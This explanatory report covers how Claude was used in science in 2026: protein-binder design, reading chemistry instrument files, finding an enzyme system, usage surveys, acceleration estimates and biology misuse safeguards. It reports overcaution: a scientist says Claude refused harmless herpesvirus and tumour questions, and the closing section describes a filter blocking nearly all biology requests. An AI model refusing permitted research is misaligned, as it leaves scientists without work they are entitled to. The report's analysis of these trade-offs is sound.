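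Adaptyv Bio in Lausanne tested all 1,320 designs, and Twist Bioscience in South San Francisco tested 1,260 of them. Twist took under three weeks, according to the company's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. Neither company knew which model had made a design or how Claude had ranked it, and neither saw the other's data.

Adaptyv made the proteins in a cell-free system, fixed each one to a sensor and washed the target over it. Twist made them in human cells, with each attached to part of an antibody. The two companies agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Anthropic wrote its rule for settling disagreements after it had the results, which could have allowed some bias. But the rule had little effect on the total, which would be 336 binders instead of 354 using Adaptyv's results alone.

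The laboratories also measured how tightly the designs bound. They report this as K_D, the concentration of free binder at which half of the target molecules are occupied. A lower K_D means a tighter grip. For a simple one-to-one fit:

share of target occupied = C ÷ (C + K_D)

where C is the concentration of free binder. At 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar occupies 72% of the target, while one with a K_D of 45 occupies only 18%. Drug developers generally want tight binders because they work at lower doses. Ninety of Claude's designs had a K_D below 10 nanomolar, though some of those targets have several copies of the binding site, which makes the grip look tighter than it is.

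### RBX1 and the human competition

The two K_D values in that example are real measurements of Claude's best binder for RBX1, a small protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, and of the winner of an open competition Adaptyv had held for the same target. Adaptyv measured both on the same plate, so differences between experiments can't explain the gap.

Anthropic reported a hit rate of 40% for Claude against 3.7% for the competition. But the 40% comes only from Mythos Preview's single-target session, which was the best of the three.

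| What is counted | Designs that bound RBX1 | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, single-target session | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| All three Claude sessions | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| All three Claude sessions, by the competition's rule for a hit | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Competition entries | 9 of 245 | 3.7% |

Even on the strictest count, Claude's rate was about seven times the competition's. But the competition was open to beginners and experts, so its 3.7% rate is an average over teams of very different skill. The teams also had different budgets and rules about what they could enter. Claude had the competition's results on its reading list and could use programs that were newer or less widely known when people entered. Shanehsazzadeh acknowledges most of this and writes that the comparison is "not a controlled benchmark". The result is good evidence that Claude can compete with human designers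 on this target, but it doesn't show that Claude is ten times better than an expert with the same tools and money.

Other comparisons have similar problems. Adaptyv wrote that Claude beat the hit rates of all its competitions, while Shanehsazzadeh reports higher rates on four of the six targets. Adaptyv also reported that Claude's success rate for the enzyme 15-PGDH was more than three times the rate in its public database, but Claude's rate comes from a single binder among 30 designs. Claude did not beat the best human design against a surface protein of the Nipah virus.

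### What Claude added to the tools

In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, Wilke (2026) asked how Claude could do better than experts who use the same programs. He noted that Claude brought no new folding model or design algorithm, and that the prompt was about as long as a PhD thesis. The possible explanations he considered included newer tools, lessons from earlier work on these well-known targets, and luck.

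Two days later, after watching a video by the protein designer Brandon Frenz, Wilke thought he had the answer. *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) credits ESMFold2, a structure predictor that was only a few months old. A person had chosen that tool, since the prompt told Claude to score its designs with it. Frenz also estimated that Claude used about 100 times as much computing as the job required. By his figures, the work could cost $20,000 with Claude or less than $200 by running the right tools directly.

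Anthropic's own test of scoring methods supports part of this. It used average precision, which measures how well a score puts true binders near the top of a list, where 1 is perfect. AlphaFold3, the best predictor in an earlier comparison, reached 0.55, the fast version of ESMFold2 reached 0.62, and the three predictors together reached 0.66. That improvement is useful but seems too small to explain the whole gap on RBX1. The opposite results on TNFα also suggest that something else mattered, because Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had the same tools and very similar instructions. The difference could come from the models' choices or from chance.

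Luck probably explains less of the overall result than Wilke feared, since Anthropic reported every design it tested. Copying is also unlikely, because for 98% of the designs, a search of the Protein Data Bank found no protein whose sequence was at least 30% identical. Researchers could measure Claude's own contribution by comparing it with an expert, or with a simple script that ran the programs in a fixed order, using the same budget and scoring method.

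Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that the advance is Claude's ability to run many specialised programs from instructions in ordinary language. This interpretation fits the evidence best. Adaptyv recalls that setting up a single structure predictor once meant spending hours on obscure error messages. Claude would save some time for a laboratory with its own computational designer, while a laboratory without one could attempt work that it previously had to leave to others.

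### From a binder to a drug

A protein that attaches to a target may do nothing useful there. To treat inflammation, for example, a TNFα binder has to stop TNFα from reaching its receptor, which it may not do if it attaches to the wrong side. Claude mostly aimed at surfaces that the targets' natural partners use, which makes blocking more plausible. But the laboratories measured binding and didn't test whether the designs block anything. Nobody determined the structure of any design attached to its target, so the positions in Anthropic's images are predictions.

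Adaptyv lists the work that would have to follow, from stability and manufacturing to tests in cells, animals and people. The laboratories tested 233 binders against the mouse version of their target, and 130 attached to it as well. This should help with the animal studies, because researchers could try those 130 in mice without designing substitutes.

Anthropic acknowledged that small binders of this kind are also not a standard type of drug. The study therefore shows that Claude can do one early step well, but it does little to resolve skeptics' doubts about the later ones.

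### Later designs, and OpenAI's result

Anthropic's newer models seem to do better. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 reached a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets. The earlier study had 15, and hit rates depend heavily on which targets are chosen. Leaving out the three targets on which Mythos Preview did worst in single-target sessions would have raised its hit rate from 35% to 44% with no improvement in the model. The gain from Mythos 5.1 may therefore be much smaller than it looks. The model's tightest binders are more impressive, since on three targets they bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in Adaptyv's competitions.

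In October, an internal Claude model designed proteins to bind the nerve poisons in scorpion venom. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes a prompt and four follow-up messages, which Anthropic developed with Citrini Research, a financial research firm. Adaptyv and Twist tested 211 of the designs for binding, but an antivenom would also have to stop the poison from affecting nerves.

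OpenAI published a different kind of test on November 24, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its GPT-6.2 model created the shapes of small binders through reasoning and ordinary code, without a program like RFdiffusion. Specialised models then generated the amino acid sequences and selected which designs to test. Onava, a protein company, found that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper.

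OpenAI found at least one binder for each of its five targets, but 18 of the 35 binders were for a single inflammation signal, IL-17A, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary. OpenAI did better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their target.

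The figures of 27% and 11% are not a fair way to rank the two companies, because 11 of Claude's 15 targets were not in OpenAI's study, although four of OpenAI's five were in Claude's. Claude also got its shapes from specialised programs, while GPT-6.2 had to invent them. Claude's result is more useful to a laboratory that wants a binder now, but OpenAI's is more surprising because it suggests that a general model has learned enough about proteins to do part of what the specialised programs do. OpenAI's designs are as far from being drugs as Claude's, since their safety and effects on cells have yet to be tested.

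### Reading a chemist's instrument files

The August post also described a test in analytical chemistry, the work of finding out what a sample contains. When chemists make a compound, they have to check that it is the right one and measure how pure it is. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments at a contract laboratory and a short prompt for each. Claude worked in Claude Science without the instrument makers' software.

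The first instrument used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to produce a graph in which each peak represents one or more hydrogen atoms in the molecule. A peak's position depends on what those atoms are attached to, and its size shows how many there are. Claude turned the raw signal into a table of 18 peaks in 23 minutes. For each peak, Claude's hydrogen count was within 0.08 of the laboratory's, so the two would nearly always round to the same whole number.

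Claude also flagged four broad peaks as probably coming from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It suggested adding heavy water, which replaces such hydrogens and makes their peaks shrink or disappear. The laboratory had independently run that test three days after the first measurement. When Claude got the new file, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected this to two.

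The second instrument used liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates a sample into its components and measures the mass of their molecules. Its files were in an undocumented format. Claude worked out how to read them and confirmed its reading was correct by reproducing the instrument's recorded totals for all 2,664 scans. After 19 minutes, Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%; the laboratory's figure was 96.33%.

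Anthropic compared Claude's time with the 30 to 60 minutes a chemist typically needs per sample, and with the four days the laboratory took to deliver its finished report. Much of those four days was probably spent waiting, because chemists have other samples to handle. The laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing per NMR graph, far less than Claude's 23 minutes. The main benefit is that the chemist can do something else while Claude works, and can open the files without special software.

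This was one routine quality-control sample. A harder test would include samples in which the chemist had made the wrong compound, because missing that mistake could waste months of later work.

### Faster models for smaller budgets

The protein study used up to $10,000 of computing per target, or about 2,500 hours on a high-end Nvidia processor. Anthropic admitted in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (September 17, 2026) that the vast majority of protein designers could not afford that much. The post described an attempt to make the programs cheaper to run.

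An internal Claude model, working in Claude Science, rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source models that predict or design biological molecules. The work took just under four weeks and made the models about four times faster on average. This result is convincing because others can easily check it by running the old and new versions on the same protein and comparing the times and answers. Anthropic released the code, so laboratories that don't use Claude can benefit too.

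If all the computing in the protein study became four times faster, the maximum cost per target would fall from $10,000 to $2,500. That is still a lot for a small university group, and it doesn't include the cost of using Claude. If Frenz is right that a careful designer needs less than $200, teaching Claude to try fewer designs would save far more than speeding up each one, though the two savings could be combined.

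Claude also created a low-memory mode for large molecular systems. The models divide a system into units, such as single amino acids, and a large system can have too many units to fit in a processor's memory. In the new mode, a single machine with several Nvidia processors can make accurate predictions for systems of more than 10,000 units, so a laboratory that studies large groups of proteins might need to rent only one machine.

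Alongside the code, Anthropic and Adaptyv announced a design competition with up to $1 million in Claude credits and laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. The competition could give a better comparison than the RBX1 tests if people with and without Claude enter under the same rules. Many entrants may have to use Opus models, since Anthropic blocks protein design in its more capable Fable 5.

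### The search for new enzymes

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced on September 23 came from a more open-ended task. Claude had to find something in nature that nobody had described, with no list of targets or earlier competition to follow.

The team asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, but these enzymes copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them as a defence against viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, which used Claude Mythos 5 and a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. In each task one agent did the work and another reviewed it, and agents could start new tasks when they found something interesting.

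The search lasted 21.5 hours, with 949 agent sessions and no human input. The agents found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases. Genes that work together often sit next to each other in bacteria and viruses, so the agents also scored 3,564 families of neighbouring genes as possible partners. They then sent 19 reports to the scientists.

One agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme in bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short piece of DNA.

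The array looks like the one in CRISPR, where bacteria store pieces of viral DNA between repeats and use RNA copies of them to recognise the virus when it returns. ART lacks the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays, so it can't work in quite the same way.

| Claim about ART | Evidence by late September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The enzyme gene, partner gene and repeats occur together | Found in DNA databases |
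| The array produces a set of separate short RNAs | Confirmed in Anthropic's laboratory |
| The virus makes a lot of this RNA during an infection | Up to 8% of its RNA after 15 minutes, in published data on one virus |
| The enzyme copies RNA into DNA | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme uses the RNAs from the array | Not yet shown |
| ART does something useful for the virus | Unknown |

The RNA results show that the repeats are active rather than a meaningless pattern. A virus is also unlikely to devote 8% of its RNA to something with no function. Anthropic pointed out that the few known systems with the same set of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. This resemblance makes ART worth studying, but only experiments can show whether ART does any of those things.

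### Was the discovery Claude's?

Two weeks later, Hunt reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the discovery was causing controversy. Anthropic had written that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". How true that is depends on which part of the work counts as the discovery.

The claim is strongest for the search. Nobody told Claude to examine that stretch of DNA or look for repeats, and the agent that noticed the repeats followed up on them itself. But people chose the type of enzyme and the database, decided which of the 19 reports to pursue, and did all the laboratory work, without which ART would have been only an interesting pattern. It would be fair to say that Claude found the pattern and that people and Claude made the discovery together. The number of the other 18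 reports that lead to something real would be better evidence of Claude's ability than this one success.

Whether ART is new is harder to judge. The DNA was already in a database, so ART is new in the sense that nobody had described it as a system. That claim depends on how thoroughly Claude and the scientists searched the literature. Even if ART is entirely new, that is little evidence that it is important.

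Anthropic described a possible gene-editing tool to investors. If that tool is ART, its use in gene editing is still a hope based on what similar systems can do. The first test would be to mix the purified enzyme with RNA and the building blocks of DNA and see whether new DNA appears. The scientists would then need to repeat the test with a disabled enzyme to make sure nothing else in the tube had made the DNA. To learn what ART is for, they could remove it from a virus and see what the virus can no longer do.

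## What scientists' use of Claude shows

Most scientists ask Claude for help with more ordinary work than a two-day protein design campaign. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude*, published on November 5, 2026, gives the fullest account of these requests. It combines records of 207,049 research sessions with a survey of 528 scientists and an economic model of how much faster research could become.

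### How Anthropic chose and sorted the sessions

The sessions date from August 2 to September 30, 2026. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports about 129,000 sessions in Claude's chat and Cowork products and 78,000 in Claude Code. Anthropic left out automated requests to Claude Code and kept only core research tasks, which excludes teaching and peer review.

It also used data only from individual subscriptions, which excludes companies and universities with business plans and laboratories with the free Team seats that Anthropic began offering in late August. The results could be quite different for Novo Nordisk or Sanofi.

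To protect unpublished work, Anthropic had language models classify the transcripts and kept only the labels. The first classifier identified the scientific research sessions. The second gave each of these one field, one subfield and one task from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks. For example, if a biologist asked Claude whether treated mice lived longer than untreated ones, the record might contain only "biology", "cancer biology" and "run statistical tests".

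A language model produced much of SciNet too. Lukas Althoff, one of the study's lead authors, built it with Cristian Alamos, following the format of the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. SciNet estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each task, and Anthropic compared those estimates with the use of Claude.

Anthropic tested the second classifier on 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels. It got the field right 83% of the time and the exact task 69%. Task accuracy fell to 64% when transcripts containing the wording of the label were excluded. Real sessions are probably messier than invented ones. The broad patterns hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the labels the classifier was confident about, so they are more reliable than the figure for any single task.

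### What scientists ask for

Computer science accounted for 11.9% of sessions in chat and Cowork, engineering for 8.4% and medicine for 7.7%, but these are all large fields. Relative to their numbers, mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists and social scientists used Claude a lot, while chemists and medical researchers used it less. The imbalance was much greater in Claude Code, where computer scientists produced 32.7% of sessions despite making up 4.3% of the world's researchers. Computational biologists were also heavy users, so within the life sciences, use seems to depend on how much of the work happens at a bench or with patients.

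| Type of task | Share of research time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in both groups. The comparison with research time is rough, because a two-minute question and an all-day analysis each count as one session.

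The 528 scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for their results, followed by data gathering. Claude gets the least use in the activities they ranked highest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists Anthropic's possible explanations: gathering data is often physical work, some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or think AI is poor at it, and ideas may also come up in sessions that the classifier labelled as something else.

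The last explanation is quite likely, since each session got only one label. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's parallel study of 1,819 academic scientists, looked at individual messages. Reading and writing were again the most common uses, making up more than half of the average scientist's messages. But scientists exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked for criticism.

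### Use and ability

Anthropic also wanted to know whether scientists use Claude for the tasks it does best. It ranked the SciNet tasks by having a language model compare two at a time and judge which one AI could do better. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, gives drawing graphs and running statistical tests as examples from the top fifth. Purifying mixtures in a laboratory is in the bottom fifth.

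In chat and Cowork, scientists used Claude for tasks in the top fifth about twice as much as expected from those tasks' share of research time, and in Claude Code four times as much. They hardly used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth.

The ranking also correlated strongly (0.78) with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. This fits Eric Kauderer-Abrams's complaint that biology often has no single right answer to train on. However, the ranking comes from a language model's estimates of what AI can do, not from tests of Claude on the 7,262 tasks. A model that tended to rate AI higher on problems with checkable answers would produce much the same correlation.

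In a smaller sample from Claude Science, by contrast, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, about the same as their share of research time. In biology and biomedicine, Claude worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the work done in an average Claude Science session would take a person 10.3 hours, but the estimate doesn't subtract the time users then spent checking that work.

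### The acceleration scenarios

Anthropic used an economic model to estimate how much more research the same budget could produce in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Computer science and statistics | Laboratory sciences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone uses today's AI wherever it can help | About 2 times | 1.41 times in chemistry |
| AI does 75% of the work that isn't physical | 7 to 8 times | 2 to 3 times |
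| AI does all the work that isn't physical | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

In the first scenario, AI takes over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field. The model assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of human work. Six dollars of AI therefore replaces $95 of labour. A simplified version of the calculation is

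output = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s × 6/95)

where s is the share of hours that AI takes over. With s at 52%, output rises 1.95 times, close to Anthropic's result for statistics. With s at 100%, it rises almost 16 times. The headline figure of 16 is therefore just the assumed cost of a person divided by the assumed cost of AI, and halving the price of AI would double it.

About 40% of the work in biology, chemistry and materials science is physical. If AI did the other 60%, the simple formula would give 2.3 times as much output. Even free AI could only raise output to 2.5 times the current level, because every project would need as many hours at the bench as before. Anthropic's estimate of three to four times probably comes from assuming that scientists can partly replace expensive experiments with cheap analysis. They can sometimes do this, for instance by using a structure predictor to drop weak designs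 before anyone makes them. But Radar Digital notes that the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses.

Anthropic presents these as scenarios rather than forecasts, but they help in assessing its goal of making life sciences research and development ten times faster. Even in the most extreme scenario, biology becomes less than five times faster, and clinical trials take additional time. To reach ten times, Anthropic would need robots to do much of the laboratory work, or discoveries good enough to make many experiments unnecessary.

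### A trial with a control group

Usage records can't show whether Claude improves research. If a biologist asks for a draft of a paper, the record shows the request, but not whether the paper was correct or whether she would have written it just as quickly without Claude. Anthropic also chose what to study, and it acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' questions rather than outside researchers'.

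Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, published on December 7, 2026, comes closer to measuring the effect on research. In March the company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. It surveyed them and a control group over six months.

The scientists with Claude Code were more likely to use AI to clean data (34% vs. 25%), run analyses (42% vs. 35%) and check whether their results held up under other assumptions (39% vs. 28%). They started 14% more empirical projects, but they had not submitted or posted more papers.

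Six months is short for a social science project, so some of those papers may still come. The trial also measured the effect of *offering* Claude Code, and many people in the first group didn't use it much. Some of the control group probably adopted coding agents on their own, since regular use among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys doubled to 40% between March and October. Both problems would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on someone who actually uses the tool. Still, extra output should appear sooner among social scientists than among biologists, who often have to wait for cells to grow.

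Researchers who had chosen to use coding agents produced more than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher, but this comparison is much less reliable than the trial. In a survey for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents, and they may well have been publishing more before they started using them. Anyone who judged Claude Code by the researchers who chose to use it would have expected more papers than the trial produced.

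### Customers and early users

Anthropic's best-known accounts of scientific use all come from enthusiastic users.

| User | Reported result | Check on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk | Clinical study documents in 10 minutes instead of more than 10 weeks | None reported |
| Manifold Bio | A ranked list of targets for its latest experiments | The experiments could provide one |
| Stephen Francis, University of California, San Francisco | Genetic analyses in about a tenth of the time | His own group confirmed the results |
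| Jérôme Lecoq, Allen Institute | About 10 long reviews, when one could take two years | Reviewer agents and researchers |

Novo Nordisk's figure comes from Anthropic's October 2025 announcement, as Buntz reported. The ten minutes may cover only Claude's draft, while the original ten weeks presumably included the checks that people at a drug company have to make before a draft goes to a regulator. Even if Novo saved ten weeks on each of three trials, that would be less than 5% of the twelve years that Vas Narasimhan gave for taking a candidate to approval. The time saved could still be worth a lot of money, because every extra month on the market brings in sales.

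Manifold Bio designs medicines that travel to one organ or type of cell. It simultaneously tests how millions of possible binders, for hundreds of targets, spread through a living body. A good target has to be on the surface of the right cells, and a drug that binds it has to end up where it is needed without causing harm. Claude Science gathered evidence on these points and ranked the targets by criteria that Manifold had learned from its private data. Manifold told Anthropic that a general coding assistant could not have done the whole job in this way, but the account doesn't include the time saved or a success rate. Manifold is in an unusually good position to measure a success rate because it could compare Claude's choices with its scientists' choices in the same experiment.

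Francis is an epidemiologist who studies glioma, a type of brain tumour. His group examines how thousands of inherited gene variants, each with a tiny effect, combine to raise or lower a person's risk. His account is the best supported of the four, because the group independently validated Claude's results and had been doing this work before Claude Science existed. But the users did this checking themselves, and the tenfold figure is Francis's estimate.

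The speedup also applies only to the analysis. If analysis takes 27.6% of a research project, as SciNet estimates for the average researcher, doing it in a tenth of the time shortens a 100-week project to about 75 weeks, which is a good result but far less than a tenfold gain.

Anthropic chose which users to feature in the announcement and was unlikely to include scientists for whom Claude Science did nothing. The page would look the same whether one tester in fifty or most of them had a spectacular success. None of the accounts has a comparison group. Lecoq's team might have written its later reviews faster than its first anyway, and a company that reorganises its paperwork to introduce AI may save time because of the reorganisation.

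### How Lecoq's agents check one another

Lecoq's system writes each section of a review from its database of findings, using what Anthropic calls "actor-critic pairs". One agent writes, and a second judges the text and its citations.

Suppose the writing agent produces the sentence "Most studies found that these neurons respond more strongly to unfamiliar images", with nine references. The checking agent sees that only four of the nine findings support the claim. It objects, and the writing agent changes "most" to "some". A single agent rereading its own draft might be more likely to keep the original sentence.

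The weak point is the information that the writer and critic share. If the agent that read the papers recorded a 12% increase as 21%, the writer would repeat the mistake, and the critic would approve it unless it checked the paper. Lecoq's team is working with experts in the reviews' subjects to improve the critics.

Mackenzie interviewed Lecoq for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, in the magazine The Scientist, and got a fuller account than Anthropic's. Claude occasionally made mistakes, so the researchers had to check its reviews carefully. Claude covered far more papers than a human reviewer could, but it couldn't read those behind paywalls. Lecoq also thought people were better at connecting distant ideas and judging which papers to believe. He could tell Claude to weigh the quality of each study, but this only partly worked. He wanted models to learn to doubt what they read, a skill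 scientists spend years learning.

A review that counts papers without considering their quality can easily reach the wrong conclusion. If six small, badly controlled studies find an effect and one large, careful study doesn't, the large study may well be right. A review that concluded the effect was real could then be wrong even if all its citations were accurate.

### Scientists asked by others

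Mackenzie also spoke to Francis. He said Claude's suggestions for the next step very often included the three he had in mind, plus a couple he had not thought of. Some suggestions led nowhere, but his team found that out sooner. Early testers had asked for a "replication" button that makes Claude check its own output sceptically, and Francis said it noticeably improved accuracy. He was less happy that Claude refused some harmless questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours.

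Francis and Lecoq both had early access from Anthropic, so although this reporting is independent, the choice of scientists is only partly independent. The third scientist, Kelvin Lau of the Swiss university EPFL, did not appear in Anthropic's announcement. He liked seeing each step and the code behind it. All three planned to keep using the tool.

On the day Claude Science came out, Northeastern University asked eight of its scientists how they use AI in their research and, if they don't, whether they would like to try it, according to Poltorak. The university's headline was that Claude Science would help speed up drug discovery. Neither question was about experience with Claude Science, and almost nobody outside the early tests could have used it by then, so the headline reflects what the researchers expected.

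Scientists generally have high expectations of AI. In Anthropic's interviews, 91% wanted more AI in their research, although most also named trust and reliability as the main barrier. Those findings appear in a sales guide for a product marketed as reliable, but scientists can easily want more AI while doubting its reliability. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. In the OpenAI survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

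Anthropic's 528 respondents were more divided about how far this would go. About 40% thought AI would carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and 16% thought it never would. Most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences, so scientists as a whole are probably more doubtful.

Google's study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), is more useful because it also covers what went wrong. It draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists, who reported saving almost seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, but they also spent a lot of time checking AI's output and tended towards safer questions. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly half reported a growing backlog of hypotheses waiting to be tested in the laboratory. Doubters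 in the drug industry predicted a similar backlog one stage later, among drug candidates waiting for trials.

The scientists estimated the time saved themselves, and Google also sells AI. The backlog is more believable than the seven hours because a company has little reason to invent a backlog.

Schwartz (2026), a physicist who works closely with Claude, had a different complaint in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic. He had built a set of tools for exact calculations with Claude's help, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the results were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable", and Schwartz needed experts in each field to steer the work towards questions that mattered there. A citation checker would not catch this problem, because the results were correct.

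By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent controlled test of Claude Science. The nearest substitutes are benchmarks, which test the model more than the application. On one of them, BixBench3, the best models reproduced about half of the data files from published studies. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reviews the wider field of "AI scientists", agents that propose hypotheses and plan experiments. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several of these agents. But evidence that they can go from a hypothesis to an experiment and then to a better hypothesis is "still often anecdotal", partly because each biological test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

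A useful test of Claude Science would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could give forty laboratories the same kind of dataset, randomly choose half of them to use the application, and have experts grade the analyses without knowing which laboratories had used it. The researchers would need to count the hours spent checking the analyses as well as the hours spent doing them.

### Will fast reviews flood the literature?

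Lecoq's ten reviews are a problem only if many other people do the same. Journals rely on unpaid experts to check papers, and those experts are already busy. Codreanu and colleagues cite earlier warnings about large volumes of AI-generated text straining peer review, and about research that merely looks scientific. All three scientists Mackenzie interviewed worried about how science would adapt to AI that can write papers and analyse data so quickly. Lau added that laboratory heads short of grant money might use AI instead of hiring and training young scientists.

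Reviews are especially easy to multiply because they need no new experiments. People read a review to avoid reading hundreds of papers, and they trust its author to have left out the bad ones. With ten competing reviews of the same topic, readers would have to do some of that work themselves. Mistakes could also spread, because later papers often cite a review instead of the original study, and the next AI-written review might repeat the error from those papers.

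Anthropic replies that reviewer agents check the citations, and Lecoq's team adds human experts. The agents should help with invented references and misquoted numbers. A carefully made AI review backed by a database of findings could even be easier to check than an ordinary one.

Expert checking is harder to scale. If a 100-page review has 400 references and an expert needs ten minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 67 hours. Ten such reviews would take nearly 670 hours, or about four months of full-time work. A conscientious team might check a sample and concentrate on the most important claims. Someone who mainly wants more publications could skip the checking, and the finished review would look much the same.

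Anthropic's trial shows little sign of a flood of papers, as social scientists with Claude Code had not posted more after six months. But they were doing research with data, which takes longer than summarising others' findings, and drafting manuscripts was already the most common research task in Anthropic's usage records. When an AI-written review is submitted, journals could reduce the risk by asking for the database of findings and the name of the person who checked each section. Claude Science already stores most of what authors would need to provide the database.

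## Biological misuse and who may use which model

When Claude refused to answer Stephen Francis's harmless questions about herpesviruses, it was probably following a deliberate policy. Anthropic sells tools to biologists but restricts what its models do in biology, because knowledge used to make medicines could also help someone make a weapon. The strictest limits apply to Fable, Anthropic's most capable class of generally available models.

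### The dual-use argument

Knowledge that can be used to help or harm people is called dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only a request for help with the germ or the venom might not be able to tell its purpose.

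Anthropic thought this ambiguity had become more dangerous because Fable 5 outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks. Anthropic's tests suggested the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which notes that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

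Wrongly answering a question can do far more harm than wrongly blocking one, and this is a better argument for blocking ordinary users than the threat from states. A scientist whose question is wrongly blocked may lose an afternoon, while a successful attack could kill a huge number of people. A filter on one company's product would probably hinder a state programme less than it would hinder a small group, because the state has trained scientists and other sources of help.

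But that argument could justify blocking almost anything, and people also die if slower research delays a medicine. The right limit depends on how much danger the model adds and how much research the block delays, and both are very hard to estimate.

### The rules from June to December 2026

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity organisations. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions in some areas. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also planned to give selected researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

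Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests. Making the filter more precise first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. When the filter blocks a request, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead.

On August 7, Anthropic announced changes that cut these switches by about 85% in its own tests. People could ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

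| Who is asking | Model in August 2026 | Model in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patient or student with an everyday question | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
| A professional biologist or chemist | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
| A life scientist whom Anthropic has vetted | A Mythos-class model, for the first participants | Mythos 5.2, or Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

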